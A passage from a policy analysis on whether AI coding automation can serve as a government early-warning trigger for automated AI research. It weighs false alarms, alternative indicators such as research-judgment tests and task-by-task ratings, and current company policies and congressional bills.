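| Judgment lags | Early: 27 − 6 = 21 months | Early: 18 − 6 = 12 months |
| Judgment arrives with coding | Barely early enough: 9 − 6 = 3 months | Late: 0 − 6 = −6 months |
| The last stretch is slow | Early: 18 − 6 = 12 months | Late: 0 − 6 = −6 months |

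The full trigger works only if research judgment lags coding skill by more than the government's delays. The partial trigger gives some warning in all three cases, but the 12 months in the bottom row are misleading if the government mainly wants warning of faster progress. Research doubles its pace six months after the partial trigger fires, just as the government's response begins. The full trigger fires a year after that. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) also notes that a runaway acceleration could begin well before full automation, because AI would already be helping a great deal.

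The present situation looks closest to a slow last stretch, given the trouble OpenAI's agents have with serving code and the faster progress at Anthropic. If AI contributed less to that progress than METR thinks, the first case becomes more likely.

Either trigger would be a false alarm if the step from coding to research needed a scientific idea that took a decade to find. The alarm would also be partly false if an automated researcher arrived but changed less than expected. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* describes a mild outcome in which automated research causes a single jump in the pace of progress, much as reasoning models did. New models used to come every six to nine months, and after reasoning models they came every three or four. Another such jump might mean a noticeably better model every month or two. That is far from an explosion, but a regulator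 that audited twice a year would find three to six new models each time.

### What each error costs

If the warning comes late, officials have to deal with research that is already moving faster than they can follow. CSET expects automated research to produce fewer results that people can understand and to leave less time for reviewing them. A late warning also does harm before it fires, because officials may take its absence as evidence that they still have time.

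How much harm an early alarm does depends on the response. Sending in auditors a year too soon wastes some money and engineers' time, but slowing research that early could delay new medicines and economic growth. IFP gives those possible delays as reasons not to slow research lightly. A false alarm does the same direct harm and also makes officials less likely to act on the next alarm.

That loss of trust can be rapid. Suppose officials think a trigger is equally likely to be good or poor. A good trigger is right in 80% of its alarms, and a poor one in 20%. After one false alarm, the chance that the trigger is good falls from 50% to 20%. After two it is

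$$\frac{0.2^2}{0.2^2 + 0.8^2} \approx 6\%$$

Officials would be reasonable to ignore the third alarm, even though the trigger might have been good all along.

An early alarm also looks exactly like a false one until the event happens. When judgment lags, the partial trigger fires 27 months before the Superhuman AI Researcher arrives, which is long enough for critics to dismiss the warning because nothing has happened.

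Something similar has already happened with the share of code that AI writes. Narayanan recalls that in 2025 many people expected software output to explode and engineers to become obsolete once AI wrote nearly all the code. AI now writes roughly that much of the code at many companies, but they still need engineers, they release software only moderately faster, and it is unclear whether their users are better off. A government warning set to fire when AI writes 90% of a company's code would have fired at Anthropic by September 2026, and it is too soon to tell whether that warning would have been false or just early.

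### Why a government might still watch coding

Coding is the part of AI research that outsiders can measure best. CSET ranks the work in four levels: engineering, conducting experiments, coming up with ideas, and strategy and leadership. In January 2026 it knew of several benchmarks for engineering, a few for experiments and none for the top two levels. TasteVal has since covered part of the third. Benchmarks can also give earlier warning than company records, because a model has an ability before a company reorganizes its work around it.

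If coding ability is measured correctly, a coding trigger will also fire by the time AI research is fully automated, because an AI that does all of AI research must be able to code. A trigger based on layoffs, for example, might never fire, because a company could automate its research and keep its staff.

Automated coding may be worth a warning even if research judgment takes much longer to automate. Owen (2024) interviewed AI researchers for *Automation of AI R&D*, and they thought engineering would be easier to automate than coming up with ideas. Most of them also predicted that an AI able to solve the engineering tests of the time would significantly speed up AI research.

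Governments can see much of the progress in coding without any company's cooperation. They can run a coding test on any public model, including foreign ones. They can also look at businesses that use the same models to write ordinary software. CSET suggests watching those businesses' hiring and the size of the tasks they give to AI. This evidence is indirect, but it would be hard for a handful of AI companies to hide.

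### Why coding could mislead

Public models lag behind what companies can do, because AI companies often use new models for their own research before releasing them. CSET thinks this gap could widen as research becomes more automated. Outsiders can run a coding test on public models, but that advantage would then be worth least when progress was fastest. If the gap reached six months, the test would give six months less warning than the same test on internal models.

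Narayanan objects that automated coding need not lead to faster progress. Delegating tasks to AI, automating those tasks, automating the whole process and making faster progress are separate steps, and none guarantees the next. People may keep doing the work between tasks, which is essential but hard to describe well enough to hand over. Narayanan also argues that individual scientists have become more productive while scientific progress overall has slowed by most measures. AI could make this worse if everyone uses similar models and ends up with similar ideas.

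That is a serious reason to expect false alarms, though companies that train AI may differ from most of science. They can measure whether a change lowers a model's error, so they should notice sooner if extra productivity isn't producing better models.

Choosing a threshold is a harder problem for a coding trigger. Leading companies may already have passed any threshold low enough to help if research judgment arrives quickly. A threshold high enough to avoid false alarms would trigger late in the two cases where a government most needs the warning. Better coding tests can't remove this trade-off, because it comes from not knowing how far research judgment lags behind coding skill.

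Officials can reduce the trade-off by responding differently to different alarms. Partial automation of coding could lead to closer measurement, which is a small enough burden that officials could tolerate several false alarms. They would need other evidence before imposing anything more burdensome.

### What else to measure

**Tests of research judgment** measure the missing skill directly, but a trigger based on them can also fire early. One set at the level of the best human experts on TasteVal would already have fired, although TasteVal covers only short projects and leaves out problem choice. How a company allocates its computing might show more. CSET suggests comparing the amount used for experiments designed mainly by AI with the amount used for those designed mainly by people. A manager who lets AI direct expensive experiments presumably trusts its judgment. However, the figure would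 lag behind ability, and companies may consider it a trade secret.

**The pace of progress** is closest to what worries governments, and it matters whatever the cause, but it is slow to measure. Even a very short trend of four successive models spans three intervals, or 9 to 12 months if a model comes out every three or four months. If better models came out more often, the delay would be shorter, but so would the time left to act. The result can also depend on whose benchmarks are used. IFP notes that in August 2026 Anthropic's benchmarks suggested its models were on a new, faster trend, while Epoch AI's independent benchmarks showed no recent speed-up.

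**The share of research that AI leads** covers more of the job than a measure of coding does, and companies can estimate it, as Anthropic did in August when it reported 26%. But according to Narayanan, the highest level of automation on Anthropic's chart was still zero, and it is unclear what reaching it would look like. A government could easily set a threshold at 50% or 80% without knowing whether either number was meaningful.

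**Task-by-task tracking** would show what such a percentage leaves out. Economists study automation with O\*NET, a database of the tasks in about 1,000 American jobs, but its descriptions are too broad for this purpose. For example, one task for computer researchers is to analyze problems and develop solutions involving hardware and software. Epoch AI therefore listed more than sixty tasks done at frontier AI companies, in six categories. The category for running experiments and services includes watching training runs, keeping processors working and keeping models available to users.

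Epoch AI rates each task from 0 to 5. At 2, AI helps with parts of the task while a person does most of the work. At 3, AI does large pieces under close direction. At 4, it completes most of the task from a general request while a person supervises, and at 5 it needs little or no human involvement. Epoch AI lists tasks separately if companies might automate them at very different times, and it divides work that involves taste especially finely. OpenAI's agents, for example, succeed far more often at watching training runs than at writing serving code, and a single average would hide that difference.

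The list of tasks also guards against what Epoch AI calls streetlighting, or extending whichever trend is easiest to measure. It shows whether a benchmark covers tasks like fine-tuning a small model or harder-to-measure ones like coordinating five projects with no clear standard of success.

Turning the ratings into a trigger would still be difficult. The ratings are subjective, and nobody knows which tasks AI must take over before progress speeds up sharply. Some tasks could become unnecessary. For example, AI systems may not need to write each other memos. People could also find new tasks that AI can't do, a possibility CSET calls the "expanding pie". And if AI research stopped resembling human research, a list based on human work might not show the change at all.

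A government could combine several indicators, but it would have to decide how many must trigger before it issues a warning. Suppose there are three indicators, and each misses 30% of real events and has a 10% chance of a false alarm in a quiet year. If their errors are independent, the results are as follows.

| Rule | Real events missed | False alarms in a quiet year |
|---|---|---|
| Any one indicator is enough | 2.7% | 27% |
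| At least two must agree | 21.6% | 2.8% |

Any one indicator could reasonably be enough to send in auditors, while restrictions on research could require two. The indicators' errors wouldn't be independent, because much of the data would come from the same few companies. An indicator from outside those companies would therefore add more information than another internal one, which is a good reason to keep a coding test in the set.

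### Current thresholds and proposals

None of the main proposals relies on coding alone. At a two-day workshop, 20 experts from universities, companies, civil society and government agreed on two thresholds for autonomous AI research: AI agents significantly automate or accelerate AI development, or rapid autonomous improvement to catastrophic capabilities becomes possible. Coding contributes to both, but an AI that wrote all the code without changing the pace of research would raise far less concern than one that sped research up.

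Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI-accelerated progress, which applies if the company observes the acceleration or expects it. In a securities filing on November 10, 2026, Anthropic said it had met the threshold based on expected future models and its overall rate of progress, not what it had observed from current models. Allowing a forecast to trigger the threshold recovers some of the time lost to measurement, which is an advantage over waiting for an Automated Coder. But Anthropic makes the forecast itself, and its policy governs its own conduct without obliging a government to do anything.

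GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, published in September 2026, first recommends getting the information to governments. Its more than a dozen authors include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic, and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. They want companies to report how far they have automated their research, how fast AI is progressing, how they divide their research spending, and whether AI takes part in high-stakes research decisions. The last item is unusually close to research judgment. They also propose embedded auditors and a speed limit on the growth of capabilities, which would make the pace of progress the trigger.

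IFP treats coding as one signal among several. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* lists five kinds of information that IFP wants companies to disclose. They include AI's ability to automate specific research tasks, which would cover coding, and each company's progress toward automating its research. IFP leaves the exact thresholds open but argues that concrete ones could help opposing camps agree, since people who expect AI to stall give up little by accepting a rule that takes effect at a level they think AI won't reach. CSET's workshop found that each camp could explain away contrary evidence, so it would help to agree on the thresholds before the evidence arrives.

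IFP also wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, to have at least $84 million a year and a direct line to senior officials. Both would shorten the delays. By contrast, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the July letter from employees of frontier companies, does not specify a trigger for pacing AI development.

Amodei's proposal would require outside testing of any model trained with more than a set amount of computing. The tests would cover four risks, one of which is automated research that could make the other three arrive sooner. They might well include coding, but coding skill wouldn't determine which models need testing.

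According to Hashim and colleagues, the three main bills in Congress would all create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. These bills also don't start with a coding-based warning.

| Bill | Main mechanism | Coding as a trigger |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Audits, incident reports and risk assessments | No |
| MONITOR Act | Government approval before a company releases an advanced model | No |
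| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies; possible limits on how fast capabilities grow | No |

The original FRONTIER Act would have varied its requirements by developer size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The revised version sets no binding federal safety standards. Evaluations under any of the bills could include coding tests, but a coding result alone wouldn't trigger the main mechanism.

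A rule that applies only when a company releases a model is poorly suited to automated research, because the company can use the model internally for months first. CSET urges lawmakers to consider internal use for this reason, and notes that the EU's AI Act may not cover such use outside the EU. The evaluators proposed in the SAFE AI Act would be better placed to observe internal use.

Mandatory reporting also has drawbacks. Some participants in CSET's workshop who had worked in government said companies were quite willing to share information informally, and strict legal duties could give company lawyers more control over what officials hear. A law can also keep an outdated measure in force. A time-horizon threshold would have looked sensible in 2025, but the AI Futures Project has since come to doubt that measure. A regulator with the power to revise the list of indicators could deal with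 this problem. CSET suggests detailed reports to the government and more general ones to the public.

Hashim and colleagues say most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start. If the bill became law on January 1, 2027, they would begin in July 2028. That would be about six months before the date in Kokotajlo's August forecast for the Superhuman AI Researcher, but after the date in the AI Futures Project's November forecast.
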